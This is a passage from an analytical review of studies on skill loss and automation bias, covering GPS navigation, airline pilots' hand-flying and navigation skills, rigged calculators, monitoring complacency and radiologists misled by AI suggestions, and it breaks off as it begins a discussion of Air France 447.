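GPS use may be only weakly correlated with the size of the hippocampus, even if both are correlated with spatial strategy. Suppose that the correlation between GPS use and spatial strategy is −0.2, and that between spatial strategy and hippocampus size is 0.4. If GPS use is linked to hippocampus size only through strategy, the correlation between them is −0.2 × 0.4, or −0.08. A study would need more than 1,200 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this correlation, and detecting it would not show that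 GPS use had caused any shrinkage.

The brain scans by Javadi and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, not changes in its size, so they don't show whether GPS use shrinks it. To show shrinkage, researchers would have to scan people before and after a long period of GPS use and compare them with similar people who used it less.

Later writers often leave out these steps. Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* moves from describing people who "just tap the location" on their phones to discussing the role of the hippocampus in mental mapping. *The GPS for Thinking* (2026), a paper about students who use AI, treats it as established that habitual turn-by-turn guidance impairs spatial memory and the engagement of the hippocampus. The claim about the hippocampus goes beyond the scans, which did not test the effects of habit.

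### Different ways of using GPS

Some philosophers object to the idea that GPS removes a skill from the brain. In *Being Where?* (*Review of Philosophy and Psychology*), Mingon, Gillett and Sutton (2026) argue that people have always relied on other people, shared customs and familiar surroundings to find their way. They say spatial memory was more like a patchwork than a detailed map even before GPS. In their view, the effects of GPS depend on how people use it. Some stop engaging with their surroundings, while others combine the device with their own expert knowledge.

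Topete and colleagues found that students used GPS most often to check traffic and arrival times, which even someone who knows a city perfectly can't work out from memory. They also used it less in places they knew better, whether or not they thought they had a good sense of direction. A study that measures only hours of GPS use doesn't distinguish a commuter checking for traffic jams from a visitor following every instruction.

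Despite this objection, the visitor could still lose something, because a patchy memory can get worse. If passive use of GPS is harmful, passive users are the people researchers should study over time.

How much it would matter to lose navigation skills also depends on where a person travels. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit in northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. A GPS device can show the most direct route, but not whether it is safe. A traveller who can read the land can choose a safer route, and can still get home if the device breaks down.

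## Which flying skills survive years of automation

Airline pilots, like travellers in the Arctic, may have to keep going after a navigation device fails. Pilots are easier to study than GPS users because they all learned to fly by hand, and researchers can safely switch off the automation in a simulator.

### What each cockpit system takes over

Airliners became automated one task at a time. The dates in the table come from *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides.

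| System | Introduced | What it does | What the pilot does without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 1914 | Moves the controls to steer, climb and descend | Moves the controls by hand |
| Autothrottle | 1945 | Adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed | Moves the thrust levers |
| Flight director | 1950s | Works out which control movements are needed and displays them as commands | Works them out from the instruments |
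| Flight management computer | 1983 | Stores the whole route, calculates distance, time and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg | Follows a chart, keeps track of position and sets up the navigation radios for each leg |
| Electronic warning system | 1983 | Monitors the aircraft's systems, identifies failures and recommends what to do | Notices a wrong reading and finds out which instrument is at fault |

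The first three systems mainly replace hand-eye flying skills, and the last two replace cognitive flying skills.

A pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the flight director on has to move the controls, but only to follow the commands on the display. In raw data flying, the flight director is off too. If a crosswind then pushes the aircraft to the left as it approaches a runway, the pilot has to notice a needle drifting, judge how fast it is moving, choose a new heading, bank towards it and level the wings before overshooting, all while checking height and speed.

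Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found that some earlier writers used "manual flying" to mean only the physical handling of the aircraft, while others included the thinking that goes with it.

### Hand flying in a 747 simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both sets of skills in 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The seven captains and nine first officers had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each pilot flew to Memphis, an airport most of them did not know, in two simulator sessions on one day. Another 747 pilot sat in the second seat and did routine tasks on request, but gave no advice.

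All 16 pilots said they had practised raw data flying a great deal in early training. Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two ever also turned off the flight director to maintain their skills.

To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a route from the flight management computer through an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned height, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. The table totals the course, speed and height assignments with at least one error.

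| Phase | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

The pilots met about 90 per cent of their assignments on raw data, though most hardly ever flew that way. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skills get rusty but survive largely intact if pilots learned them well.

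The missed approach is an exception. Pilots flying it on raw data made 15 errors, and 12 of these were speed errors, out of 32 speed assignments. With the flight director on, they made two speed errors out of 32. But the researchers write that speed errors were more likely with the flight director, which contradicts their own table. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reprints the table and quotes the contradictory sentence without comment.

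The table is more likely to be right than the text. The text reports an odds ratio of 9, which matches the table's numbers: (12 ÷ 20) ÷ (2 ÷ 30) = 9. The ratio could be 9 with the labels either way round, but pilots also made more errors on raw data during the approach, and Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at raw data flying. They probably swapped the names of the two conditions in the text.

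If so, "largely intact" slightly overstates how well their skills survived. In the busiest phase of the flight, pilots flying on raw data missed more than a third of their assigned speeds. Their speed errors during the arrival averaged 42 knots, compared with 15 knots with the flight director.

### Navigating without the computer

The researchers then took away the flight management computer. Pilots had to navigate with printed charts and radio beacons on the ground, which show an aircraft's bearing from the beacon. All 16 had trained extensively with these beacons, but none still practised using them without the computer.

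Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. The beacons themselves caused little trouble, since 15 of the 16 pilots tuned the radio correctly and 15 reached the beacon. Most of the errors came later, when pilots had to keep track of where they were and what came next:

| Task | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Descend to the heights on the chart | 4 of 16 |
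| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

The missed approach point is where a crew must give up the landing if they can't see the runway. The four pilots who had not set the final approach course passed two or more nautical miles east of it. Three others announced that they had reached it at least three nautical miles too early or too late.

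The four pilots who missed a descent had read the correct height on the chart and said it aloud, so they could clearly still read a chart. They may have lost the habit of following a flight step by step, which would be skill decay, or been thinking about something else, which would be an attention lapse.

Altogether, the pilots made errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks, or 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the assignments they flew on raw data. The two figures use different standards, so we can't tell from them how much worse the cognitive skills were. But navigation errors can be harder to correct, because a pilot who has lost track of the missed approach point may not know that anything is wrong, while one who is 12 knots too fast can see it on the speed indicator.

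The pilots also navigated with the computer, but Casner and colleagues don't report how often the pilots made the same errors with it, and they didn't test crews who still used beacons every day. Pilots may have made a fair number of mistakes with beacons and charts even when they had nothing else.

### False readings with the warnings off

In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that normally tell pilots about a failed instrument. They then made the pilot's altimeter and heading indicator give false readings, while the other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit kept working. Finally, they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

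| What pilots did | False altimeter | False heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Left the assigned height or heading, or reached a stall warning | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Worked out what had failed | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each failure, but many followed the faulty instrument anyway. Three-quarters strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude by following the faulty altimeter, including all five who did not check the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who did.

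When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew until the control column began to shake, which warns that the wings are about to lose lift. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the rest had between four and 13.

These numbers are alarming, but they can't show that automation weakened the pilots' ability to handle failures. The copilot was not allowed to point out problems or suggest solutions, and no cockpit instrument gave a reliable airspeed. Pilots who had never used an autopilot might have done just as badly, and the researchers didn't test any. The 16 pilots were also volunteers, who may have been more confident than average, and nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers.

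The practice airlines provided did not seem to help. Seven of the pilots said their refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. NASA similarly lists general skills that pilots "never really acquired" separately from skills that have faded, and notes that airlines practise each kind of abnormal event with a single example. A pilot who has rehearsed one failure many times may never have learned a general method for working out which instrument is wrong, and more hand flying would not teach it.

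### Wandering thoughts and errors

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. In the hand-eye test, they were thinking about something unrelated 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent when following the flight director and 7 per cent when flying on raw data. In the navigation test, the figure was 20 per cent with the flight management computer and 5 per cent without it.

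Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (correlation 0.76). Mind wandering was not significantly related to errors in the hand-eye test.

Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 16 pilots. The standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation errors and about 0.42 to 0.91 for stall warnings.

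Casner and colleagues propose that pilots can keep their cognitive skills by mentally following what the computer does, and lose them if they let their minds wander. A pilot who checks each new course against the chart is still practising navigation while the computer navigates. If this is right, skill loss depends less on the autopilot than on what pilots do with the time it frees.

But the researchers measured mind wandering on the same day as the errors, so they can't tell whether it had weakened the pilots' skills over the years. It may instead have distracted them during the navigation test. Distraction is less likely to explain the stall warnings, because every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the airspeed. Less able pilots may also have been more prone to mind wandering from the start.

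### Pilots with more and less recent practice

In 1995, Veillette compared the hand flying of crews from two versions of the same jet, one highly automated and one with mostly traditional instruments. According to Ebbatson, crews from the automated version followed their course and approach path less accurately in the simulator. This is the most direct comparison of pilots with and without automation, but Veillette did not record how much hand flying each pilot had done.

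For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues point out in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that these pilots had also overrated their own skills.

Ebbatson tested whether recent practice makes a difference, using 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline who had just completed their regular licence check. In the simulator, they flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then climbed away because cloud hid the runway. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 per cent were weaker but still tolerable.

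In the month before the test, the pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand, with an average of three. Those who had flown more held their speed more steadily during the approach. After adjusting for total flying hours, the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, with an interval from about −0.65 to −0.16. Recent practice was thus associated with about 19 per cent of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed. Total flying hours were unrelated to any measure of performance.

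Ebbatson, who published the results with colleagues in a journal in 2010, concludes that recent practice matters more than hand-flying experience over a whole career. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the p-values in the thesis fit a one-tailed test for recent practice but a two-tailed test for career experience. If both were given two-tailed tests, recent practice would be significantly linked to five measures and career experience to six. However, the six measures linked to career experience all describe how the pilots moved the controls, and only recent practice was linked to how well the aircraft held its speed.

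Pilots who are good at hand flying may choose to do more of it, which could also explain the correlation. Ebbatson acknowledges that a pilot's attitude to hand flying may affect how often they practise.

Comparing long-haul and short-haul crews reduces this problem, because the length of their flights largely determines how many landings they make. Haslbeck and colleagues selected pilots at random from one European airline, and the airline scheduled them for the test instead of asking for volunteers. The 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had made 16.6. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in the early morning with the autopilot and flight director disabled.

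Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed outside the limits for a licence test. If the groups were equally able, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time. The difference in average deviation was much clearer, with the captains deviating more than twice as far as the first officers.

But the captains were also about 20 years older, and their Airbus A340s weighed more than four times as much as the first officers' A320s. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann separated the effects of rank and type of flying by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, divided equally among captains and first officers on long-haul and short-haul flights. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice was also a better predictor than time since flight school or total flying hours.

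The difference in aircraft remains a possible explanation, but *Stirring the Pot*, a follow-up analysis, found that the link between skill and recent practice was especially evident among long-haul pilots. Aircraft size can't easily explain a difference between pilots in the same fleet.

*Flying the Needles* is good evidence that hand-eye skills suffer when pilots rarely use them. Its subtitle attributes the loss to automation, but the long-haul and short-haul Airbus crews it compared have very similar automation and differ most in how often they land. The study can't show how much of the lost practice is due to autopilots and how much to long flights.

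These results and those of Casner and colleagues are both consistent with pilots still being able to fly by hand, but less precisely. Casner and colleagues found hand-eye skills largely intact, but they counted only large errors. A pilot can follow the approach path less precisely than a colleague and still stay well within 300 feet and 10 knots. Even among the long-haul captains, 20 of 27 stayed within the licence limits.

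### Flight planning with and without automation

In an experiment on cognitive skills published in 2020, Volz and Dorneich randomly chose which students used automation. They taught the students, who had no experience of flight planning, to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel use with a circular slide rule, and trained them until they got every question right on a practice test.

Forty-six students then completed five trials, two weeks apart. One group used the slide rule every time. A second group used it in the first and last trials, but in the middle three used an electronic version that did the calculations. A third group alternated between the two tools. The table shows the average share of correct answers in the first and last trials, which everyone did with the slide rule.

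| Group | First trial | Last trial | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time (18 students) | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Alternating (12 students) | 83% | 47% | 36 points |
| Electronic version in between (16 students) | 77% | 37% | 40 points |

The group that relied on the electronic version lost twice as much as the group that always used the slide rule (effect size 0.79). Students in the electronic group also found the last trial more demanding than the first, while those in the slide rule group did not.

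This is skill decay, because the students had already learned the method. But the result is fragile. The p-value for the difference in decline was 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05. The electronic group also happened to start seven points ahead, which accounts for part of its larger fall. In the last trial it was 13 points behind, but chance could easily produce that gap with groups this small. Thirteen of the original 59 students had dropped out.

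Volz and Dorneich did not include a group that did no planning between the first and last trials, so their experiment can't show whether the electronic version did any harm beyond replacing practice. The students' scores fell more the longer they had gone without the slide rule, which suggests that using the electronic version was about as useful as not practising. Eight weeks is also a long break for someone who has just learned a method, and an experienced pilot would probably lose less.

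*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight airline pilots who were still flying with eight who had been away for six to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator while the researchers recorded what the pilots said and did.

Pilots who had been away longest were slightly slower to gather information, combine it and make estimates. Planning, prediction and communication held up better. Knowledge of the automation faded more than knowledge of basic flight controls and engines. Automation therefore adds to what pilots can forget, such as which page of the flight management computer holds a particular piece of information.

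Half of the pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. Those who were still flying had as much trouble as the others, so time away from flying did not explain every difficulty. The pilots may never have learned the task properly, or they may seldom need it. With only eight pilots in each group, and four for each type of aircraft, the study is more useful for choosing which skills to examine than for measuring how quickly they fade.

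### Decay, missed learning and unknown causes

The best evidence of skill decay in airline pilots concerns the precision of their hand flying. All the pilots had to meet a standard to get a licence, but those with little recent practice now fly less accurately than those with more. Total flying hours and time since flight school matter less than recent practice, as one would expect if the skill fades without use. A stronger test, as Ebbatson suggests, would measure the same pilots before and after they moved from a less automated aircraft to a highly automated one.

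Decay is also a plausible explanation for the 747 pilots' trouble with navigation. They had learned to use beacons and charts but no longer practised. Students in the flying experiment first reported in 1960 also kept control of an aircraft better than they remembered procedures. But Casner and colleagues can't separate decay from attention lapses or from mistakes the pilots would always have made. As with the supermarket cashiers, retesting the pilots after a few practice sessions would help, as would warning some of them beforehand to follow the chart closely.

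These studies also don't give a rate at which airline pilots lose cognitive skills. Leonidov's 2025 review and training proposal, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, wrongly credits Casner and colleagues with finding a decline of about 30 per cent over four months without practice. They tested each pilot on only one day, so they could not have measured a decline. The figure may combine two unrelated numbers from their paper: mind wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in navigation errors, and the students in the old flying experiment had a four-month break.

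The mistake matters because Leonidov uses the figure to estimate how often pilots need to practise. If skill fell by 30 per cent in four months at a constant proportional rate, it would drop below the proposed minimum of 80 per cent after about two and a half months. The 747 study can't support that training interval, though the interval may be sensible.

Failing to learn flying skills in the first place could become a bigger problem as fewer pilots start out on simple aircraft. Friedrich (2021) repeats Veillette's concern that pilots who train on highly automated flight decks may never get the chance to develop extensive hand-flying skills. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results may no longer hold if schools spend less time teaching pilots to handle the aircraft and scan the instruments.

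So far, the comparison of long-haul and short-haul crews gives little support to the idea that young pilots can't fly by hand. The short-haul first officers were about 30 years old on average and had left flight school less than five years earlier. They had far fewer flying hours than the long-haul captains but flew more accurate approaches. However, they were landing an aircraft about every other day, so their results can't show how well they will fly after 20 years on long-haul routes.

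## Whether users notice when the machine is wrong

A pilot can have the skill to spot a faulty instrument and still follow it, as most pilots in Casner and colleagues' study did with the false altimeter.

To correct a machine's error, a person has to check the output, recognise that it is wrong and trust that judgement over the machine. Suppose a bookkeeper checks half of the figures her software produces, recognises 80 per cent of the errors among them and overrules the software on 90 per cent of those. She corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of all the errors. Recognising every error in the figures she checks would raise this to only 45 per cent, whereas checking every figure with her present skill would raise it to 72 per cent.

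Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers study it by deliberately making a machine fail and counting how many people notice.

### Calculators rigged to give wrong answers

Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, describes an early experiment in which Reys and colleagues wired a calculator to give wrong answers. They asked students and adults who were good at estimating to make estimates and then check them on the calculator. Even these skilled estimators usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong.

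Four decades later, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, measured how wrong an answer has to be before people react. They told American undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program, and gave them an on-screen calculator that worked properly on most problems. They counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student retyped the sum or gave the right answer despite the calculator's display. When the calculator gave correct answers, almost nobody retyped these sums.

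In the first study, the calculator added 15 per cent to two answers. In the second and third, it added 120 per cent to the same two answers and made two other errors, a wrong sign and an impossible size. Students in the third study could win a $5 gift card for doing well. The table includes only students who used the calculator on the problem.

| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, with prize |
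|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | Not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | Not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | About 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

(Two of the percentages printed in the paper don't match its counts, so these follow the counts.)

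Most students accepted a calculator's answer of 60 for the difference between 1942 and 1994, although they could have seen that 1942 plus 60 is 2002. In pilot tests, LaCour and colleagues also tried adding 30, 60 and 90 per cent to the correct answers, but only adding 120 per cent made many more people suspicious.

Half of the students saw only the numbers to subtract, and the other half had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. When the researchers compared the three studies, the bigger error clearly raised suspicion only among students with the worded problems. Someone can tell that 114 is the wrong age for the grandmother without doing the arithmetic. In the second study, wording the problems this way multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight.

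Delaying the calculator's answer by four seconds, which might have given students time to estimate, made no difference. Students offered the prize were no more suspicious than the others, though they did better on a separate maths test. This is weak evidence about motivation, because the prize was small and the researchers compared separate groups of students rather than offering it at random.

Some of these failures may reflect missing skill. LaCour and colleagues found that roughly 15 per cent of students didn't know offhand how to work out 15 per cent of 21, and such students may have had no idea roughly what 6,766 ÷ 12 should be. But most of the four-fifths of undergraduates who missed the error in 1994 − 1942 probably could do the subtraction and never checked the answer. Students who did become suspicious kept using the calculator as often as before.

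### Steady machines and missed faults

A calculator's user asks for each answer, but someone monitoring an automatic system may have nothing to do for long periods and still has to notice when the system fails to act. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on this, with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

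In a simple flight simulation, the participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted from the middle. Usually a red warning light came on and the system corrected the fault. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

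For one group, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half the group, and nine of the 16 for the other half. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The two groups therefore had the same average number of missed faults to find.

The two groups did about equally well only in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the varying system were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the steady system were still catching few. In the last 20 minutes the researchers turned the system off. The people used to the steady system improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

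Lack of skill can't explain the gap, because both groups had caught most faults in training, when they watched the gauges without help. This is the clearest example here of an attention lapse, since people who could do the task by hand stopped doing it well once a machine was doing most of it.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with what Langer called premature cognitive commitment, an attitude that forms when a person first encounters a device and strengthens with repetition. In their account, people whose system behaves the same way for 20 minutes decide how good it is and stop reconsidering, while those whose system misses two faults in one block and seven in the next have to keep reassessing it.

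This would also explain why people with the steady but poor system did no better than those with the steady and good one, which surprised the researchers. The poor system missed seven faults in every block, compared with two for the good one, so its users had far more evidence that it needed watching. But the four subgroups averaged only six people each, so a moderate difference between them could easily have gone undetected.

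"Complacency" may be an unfair word for some of these missed faults. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and to supervise the gauges as well. In the second experiment, where the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly every fault whether the system was steady or not. People doing all three tasks seem to have missed faults because they were attending to the work that plainly needed them, which is reasonable when the system usually copes. The researchers recorded missed faults but not glances at the gauges, so the results can't show whether people looked too rarely or looked without taking anything in.

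Most real systems are much more reliable than these. If faults were just as frequent, a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss about one an hour, and its user would have little chance to learn that it missed any. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the problem to persist at that level of reliability, but they didn't test it.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) studied where pilots' attention goes. They had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours, fly an arrival into New York in a simulator. The pilots had to cross one point at an assigned height and another at an assigned height and speed. As in the tests of hand flying, an experimenter asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about.

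Unlike the pilots in those tests, these pilots could choose how much automation to use. The computer always steered, but the pilots could either decide when to descend or leave that to the computer too.

| When the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Flight in general | Something unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
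| Missing an assigned height or speed (28 answers) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting them (116 answers) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation (43 answers) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating it (101 answers) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight as a whole, as the designers had hoped. More automation didn't make their minds wander more. At both levels of automation, their minds wandered when the flight was going well and their hands were idle.

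The difference between when pilots were idle and when they were busy is the strongest result in the table. The difference between success and failure is less certain, because only 28 answers came when a pilot was missing a target. Casner and Schooler report a significant shift from thoughts about the task to unrelated thoughts when pilots were succeeding, but a standard test comparing unrelated thoughts with all other answers combined gives a p-value of about 0.09.

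An idle pilot whose mind wanders hasn't necessarily missed anything, and the researchers didn't test what these pilots were aware of. They tested this in a later study of monitoring, according to UC Santa Barbara, Schooler's university. Pilots missed 25 per cent of the events they should have caught. Some misses came when another task, such as talking to air traffic control, interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time, and those thoughts often led to a miss.

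Casner and Schooler conclude that if people's minds wander because everything is going well, engineers who remove more of a system's faults may make its users even less attentive to those that remain.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Unlike these pilots, radiologists who use AI can't simply look away, because they examine every image themselves. But a suggestion on the screen can still change what they decide. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how likely cancer is. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which served as training, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

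The last column of the table combines the two results for those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40, or 70 per cent. The most experienced group barely beat that, and the other two did worse.

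However, these figures don't measure how much harm the suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology magazine, notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the results with readings done without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult ones that many radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time after a perfect start, which makes the AI more like the steady system in the monitoring experiments than a product a hospital would buy.

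*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of a commercial AI tool published in July 2026. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The tool marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

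The median reader caught 71 per cent of those 14 cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it, a drop from about ten cancers to five or six. Six weeks earlier, these readers had found many of the cancers they now missed, which is much better evidence of automation bias than a low score alone.

The tool's false alarms did no such damage. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers flagged something suspicious unaided, but only two did so after the tool gave its marks scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. A wrong mark is also fairly easy to dismiss because the reader knows exactly where to look, whereas a cancer the tool missed could be anywhere.

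A less worrying interpretation is that readers became more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. They should also have missed more of the cancers that the tool marked correctly.

The eye-tracking results don't establish why readers missed more cancers with AI. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it. That drop of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain so many more missed cancers, unless readers skipped the spot where the cancer was. AuntMinnie also reports that their fixations on these cases were shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. But *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, gives those two figures for the false alarms.

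A tool that sometimes misleads its users may still help them in ordinary use. In a 2025 study by Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent longer on the areas the tool marked and less time on the rest of the breast. This helps when the tool has found the cancer, but could lead radiologists to miss a cancer when it has not.

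Both studies had a far higher share of cancers than a clinic sees. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe puts the rate in North American screening at about 0.4 per cent and warns that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Readers in a real clinic may therefore be less alert than readers in a test where half the cases are cancers.

### How far skill protects

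Dratsch and colleagues make the most direct comparison between novices and experts. When the machine's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 54 per cent, or about a third less often. The benefit of experience was clearest when the suggestion overstated the danger, because the least experienced group followed those suggestions significantly more than either of the more experienced groups.

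Skill also helped students notice calculator errors. In all three studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test, taken without the on-screen calculator, were more likely to become suspicious. The odds of becoming suspicious were between 1.7 and 3 times as high for a student one standard deviation above the average as for an average student. For a problem on which an average student had a 15 per cent chance of noticing, that would raise the chance to between 23 and 35 per cent. The more numerate students used the calculator as much as the others, so their advantage came from noticing its errors rather than from avoiding it.

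These are correlations, and people with more skill may differ in other ways, such as confidence. The other experiments can't show whether skill itself helps people notice errors, because neither Parasuraman and colleagues nor Casner and Schooler compared novices with experts. Casner and Schooler did find that pilots' minds wandered despite thousands of hours of experience.

Still, a partial benefit makes sense if skill mainly improves the middle step, recognising an error. It helps a person who is looking and is willing to disagree. It does much less for someone who isn't watching the gauges, or who makes an estimate but trusts the calculator over it. Skill is worth keeping, though, because someone who has lost it or never learned it will miss errors even when paying full attention.

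An unaided test can show whether people still have a skill, but a radiologist who passes it may miss the same cancers when a tool is running. To find out whether someone can catch a machine's errors, an employer has to test them with the machine on and plant some errors in its output.

Adding a second expert helps less than it might seem. If very experienced radiologists go wrong on 54 per cent of bad suggestions, two who erred independently would both go wrong on about 30 per cent. But seeing the same suggestion pushes both radiologists toward the same mistake, so the true figure would probably be higher.

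AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that radiologists first examine the image without AI and write down their impression. This would force them to do their own check and leave a record of every disagreement with the AI, but it would not make them trust their own judgement. In the 1980 experiment, the good estimators had already made their estimates when they saw the calculator's answer, and most of them still deferred to it.

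## What airline accidents do and do not show

People who say airline pilots can no longer fly by hand usually point to two crashes, Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013. ABC News' *Asiana Crash Hearing Highlights Pilots' Dependency on Automation* (2013) reports testimony that pilots had come to depend on automation and that this had weakened their manual skills. In both crashes, an automatic system stopped controlling part of the flight, and the pilots then failed to do something every pilot learns. Skill decay could explain this, but the official investigations found several other explanations.

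### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 carrying 228 people left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Less than four hours later, it was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected.

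The table is based on the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
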